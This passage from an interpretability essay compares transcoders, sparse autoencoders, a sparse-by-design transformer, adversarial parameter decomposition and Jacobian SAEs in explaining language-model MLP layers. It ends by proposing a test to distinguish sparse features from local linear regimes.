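The evidence that *only* these features correspond to the MLP is narrower. It includes the Jacobian comparison described earlier, in which the other features contributed almost nothing, and a comparison of separate training runs. For the latter, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons:

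| Features in the transcoder | Reappear in the other run | Copy a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger added only about 12,000 features that reappeared. Neuron copies made up most of the reappearing features in the smaller dictionary and slightly less than half in the largest.

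The results also depend on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU version with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 copied neurons. So there were at least 54,000 reproducible features that didn't resemble any one neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. As with SAEs, a feature can be reproducible without being part of the layer's mechanism.

Other results also depend on the method. In TopK transcoders, the features that didn't copy neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a typical similarity of 0.48, which suggests that training did little to favor any particular direction. In the JumpReLU transcoder examined, most features that were ever active had moved far from where they started. When TopK features started at neuron directions, the share whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

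#### What the other features do

Some features that don't copy neurons still seem useful. For common two-word phrases such as "social security", the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with 0% for single neurons.

Another example comes from translating the Russian word for "red". In Gemma 3 4B, three neurons respond to it, but one also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "teddy". A transcoder has features that respond only to "red". The output direction of one of these features is close to a weighted sum of four neurons' directions, with a similarity of 0.85.

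This case shows that the Jacobian comparison favors features that copy individual neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so such a feature automatically matches part of it. A "red" feature that blends four neurons can match only approximately, even if later layers use "red" as a single concept.

A study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B gives more direct evidence because it changes the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the part of activation space used for sums. Removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard those 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as a backup that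 matters only when the 63 are gone.

These results favour describing the layer with small pieces rather than large maps, since a highly active neuron behaves roughly like one input direction and one output direction. They support learned dictionaries less strongly. If much of what a transcoder gets right is already in the model's neurons, any new explanation should have to do better than the neurons.

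### A language model with known parts

Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model, so we can't check a dictionary against them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model whose correct features are known. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, keeps the eight most active on each token, and sets the rest to zero. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight fixed directions.

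The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. After reading a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which new passages activated it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Sparse computation is therefore a workable way to model language, though the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense one.

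Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer and gave both the correct dictionary size and active count. For each true output direction, they found the most similar direction in the dictionary:

| Method | Average similarity to the true output directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

The transcoder also did better than the SAE with other numbers of active features and other kinds of sparsity. Its task was harder, because it had to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas the SAE reconstructed the output from the output itself. Korznikov and colleagues think that having to imitate the computation rules out convenient but false features. The result supports using transcoders rather than SAEs to study mechanisms.

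The SAE's low score is surprising because the data fit its assumptions exactly. Either training settled on a poor solution or the neurons appear in too few combinations for the SAE to separate them. Even the transcoder's average of 0.709 is well short of a perfect score, despite nearly ideal conditions.

We can't use the model to choose between features and regimes, because its designers built sparse features into it. If a method finds the right directions in this model, that shows the method can find sparse features where they exist, but ordinary language models may not have them.

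In a second experiment, more relevant to ordinary models, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each sparse neuron was linked mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron was linked to about 150 sparse ones. This shows that fitting a sparse computation into fewer neurons can produce dense neurons that respond to unrelated things. But a dense MLP could have such neurons for other reasons, and this one computes with its own 1,024 neurons regardless of what it was trained to imitate.

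### Splitting the weights instead

Transcoders and MOLTs both replace a layer with a different kind of function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that do the work. Their alternative, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each of the model's own weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces:

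W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + a remainder

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs on each token, and training favors a small number of pieces per token.

Sparsity and correct outputs are not enough here either. We could invent a separate set of weights for each training text, choose it to give the right output, and declare it the only part in use for that text. The result would be a lookup table that reproduces all the training outputs. VPD rules this out by requiring the model to keep working when *any* combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces is left in, removed or weakened. Training includes a search for the combinations that do the most harm.

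The requirement also means that VPD has to count two parts as needed when they cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces stayed in use across its 24 matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 per token, or fewer than nine per matrix. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so this appears to favour small pieces over full-rank maps.

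The loss of accuracy when only the needed pieces are used weakens that conclusion. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. With only the needed pieces, the loss is at best 2.94, which the original model had already reached after 12% of its training. Some of what the 205 pieces miss may be spread thinly over many directions, and a method designed to use few pieces would not reveal it.

The "unneeded" pieces aren't always harmless. An adversarial search for a damaging combination of them shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is the right goal, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference between unused parts, but they want much more resistance than they have now.

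They also compared VPD with transcoders. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD predicted text better at the same sparsity. VPD had no clear lead when both used the same objective, although it did better than transcoders when evaluated on an objective it hadn't been trained on. Its clearest advantage is that it is less prone to splitting. As they increased the number of available pieces eightfold, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

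VPD is a biased test for regimes because it breaks everything into rank-one pieces. A full linear map for Spanish would show up as hundreds of pieces that the model always needs together. The researchers have a method for grouping pieces but rarely used it, since single pieces were usually interpretable. An easy test of the regime explanation would be to check whether a few large groups account for most tokens.

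### How features act on one another

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the links between features on either side of an MLP. They trained one SAE on its inputs and another on its outputs. If d_i is the direction of an input feature and e_j is the encoder direction of an output feature, the link between them at the input x is

e_j · J(x) d_i

where J(x) is the MLP's Jacobian. With 32 features active on each side, there are 1,024 links to compute for each token. The researchers added a penalty on the size of these links, so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features.

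In Pythia-410M, this made the links much sparser with only a slight loss of accuracy. It worked far better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights, so the sparse links reflect something the model learned.

A Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a large one by reducing input features by 1, when a typical active feature had a value of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. Most links are close to zero, though, and a pair with no effect counts as a success, so this result is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. The training method also made the links more linear than they were with ordinary SAEs.

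Even a perfect result would not settle the main question. In the layer discussed earlier, "France" promotes "food" in recipes and suppresses it in sports reports. The relationship is a straight line within each kind of text, so this pair would pass the test. But the slope differs between the two kinds, as the regime explanation predicts.

### A test that could separate the two views

Much of the evidence for sparse features, such as the tangent-space test and the agreement between SAE training runs, concerns which directions activations contain. A test that decides between the two explanations has to measure what the network does with those directions. The test proposed here combines ideas from the work above, but none of these studies has run it.

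The first step is to choose an input direction d and an output direction u, add a small amount h of d to many real activations, and run the original layer F each time:

effect at x = u · (F(x + h d) − F(x)) / h

No replacement layer is involved, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone trained one. The question is how the effect varies between contexts:

| Recipe A | Recipe B | Sports report A | Sports report B | What it favours |
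|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | A fixed feature with the same effect everywhere |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | A separate map for each regime |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.1 | −0.9 | Something other than recipes and sports |

In the third row, the A texts might be in English and the B texts in Spanish. The regimes would then be wrong, or several conditions would be acting at once.

The second row doesn't settle the question by itself. A reversed effect rules out a fixed link between two features, but a few gated features could still account for it. For example, the effect of x1 reverses in the layer that computes |x1 − x2|, and two gated features explain that layer completely. Researchers should therefore compare how well three explanations predict the effect in new contexts: one number for all text, one number per regime, and a sum over the active features.

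Most models rescale an activation before it enters the MLP, so the same step can have half the effect in one context simply because the activation there is twice as long. The measurements therefore shouldn't count a uniform change in all the effects as a change in the map. Using only directions from SAEs would favour features, so the test should also include local directions from an MFA, directions from labelled examples, and random directions.

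#### Equal length

A larger explanation will usually predict better, so the two explanations should be compared at the same size. Suppose each activation vector has 1,000 numbers and each explanation can store 100 million numbers, not counting the gates. That is enough for 50,000 features, 100 full linear maps, or about 780 maps of rank 64.

The amount in use on one input also matters, as it did in the comparison of MOLTs with transcoders. A fair report would show how accuracy changes with both totals, because regimes might look better on one and features on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues point out the deeper difficulty that a short description of the weights in use is not necessarily a short description of the computation. There is no agreed way to measure the length of a description of the computation.

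#### Changed inputs

Each explanation should then predict the result of a change before anyone makes it. The changes should include turning one feature up or down, replacing words so that the text moves into another regime, and creating combinations of features that never occurred in the training data. The score should depend on the *change* in the output:

score = 1 − ‖actual change − predicted change‖² / ‖actual change‖²

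An explanation that always predicts no change scores 0, even if it reproduces ordinary outputs well. Olah's transcoder would score badly on small changes to p.

In a gated MLP, researchers can also transplant the gates, as Schug did in a small model. For example, they could apply all the gate values from a Spanish sentence to an English one. The choice of Spanish sentence shouldn't matter much if the layer uses a single map for Spanish text, but it should matter a lot if the layer combines many small features.

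#### Networks built each way

Finally, researchers should test both methods on networks whose structure is known. One layer could add up eight of 8,192 rank-one pieces, as the Sparse Transformer does. Another could apply one of 20 full matrices, depending on the input, and a third could combine the two. All three should receive the same inputs, and the people fitting the explanations shouldn't know which layer they have.

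Each of these layers still resembles the explanation it was built to match, which would give a transcoder an advantage on the first and a mixture of linear maps an advantage on the second. Training an ordinary dense MLP to imitate each layer would reduce this advantage. The researchers would first have to confirm that each imitation still matches the original layer when the inputs are changed, because otherwise the layer's known structure would not be the correct explanation of the imitation.

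Finding sparse features in a language model is weak evidence that the model computes with them if transcoders also find sparse features in the layer with 20 matrices. Finding local linear regimes is similarly weak evidence if a mixture also finds clear regimes in the sparse layer.

#### What would count against each view

The sparse-feature explanation would be hard to defend if effects often reversed between contexts and a regime label predicted the reversals better than an equally long list of gated features. It would be even harder to defend if features also failed in new combinations, since their main appeal is that they can be recombined.

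The local-regime explanation would be doubtful if effects stayed nearly constant after adjusting for overall strength, because one shared map would then be enough. It would also fail if effects varied as much within regimes as between them and individual features explained the variation. Accuracy that kept rising as researchers added regimes, with no natural stopping point, would also weaken the explanation.

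Every comparison should include the model's own neurons and a single linear map as baselines. If neither features nor regimes explain a layer better than these baselines at equal length, their added complexity isn't helping to explain that layer.
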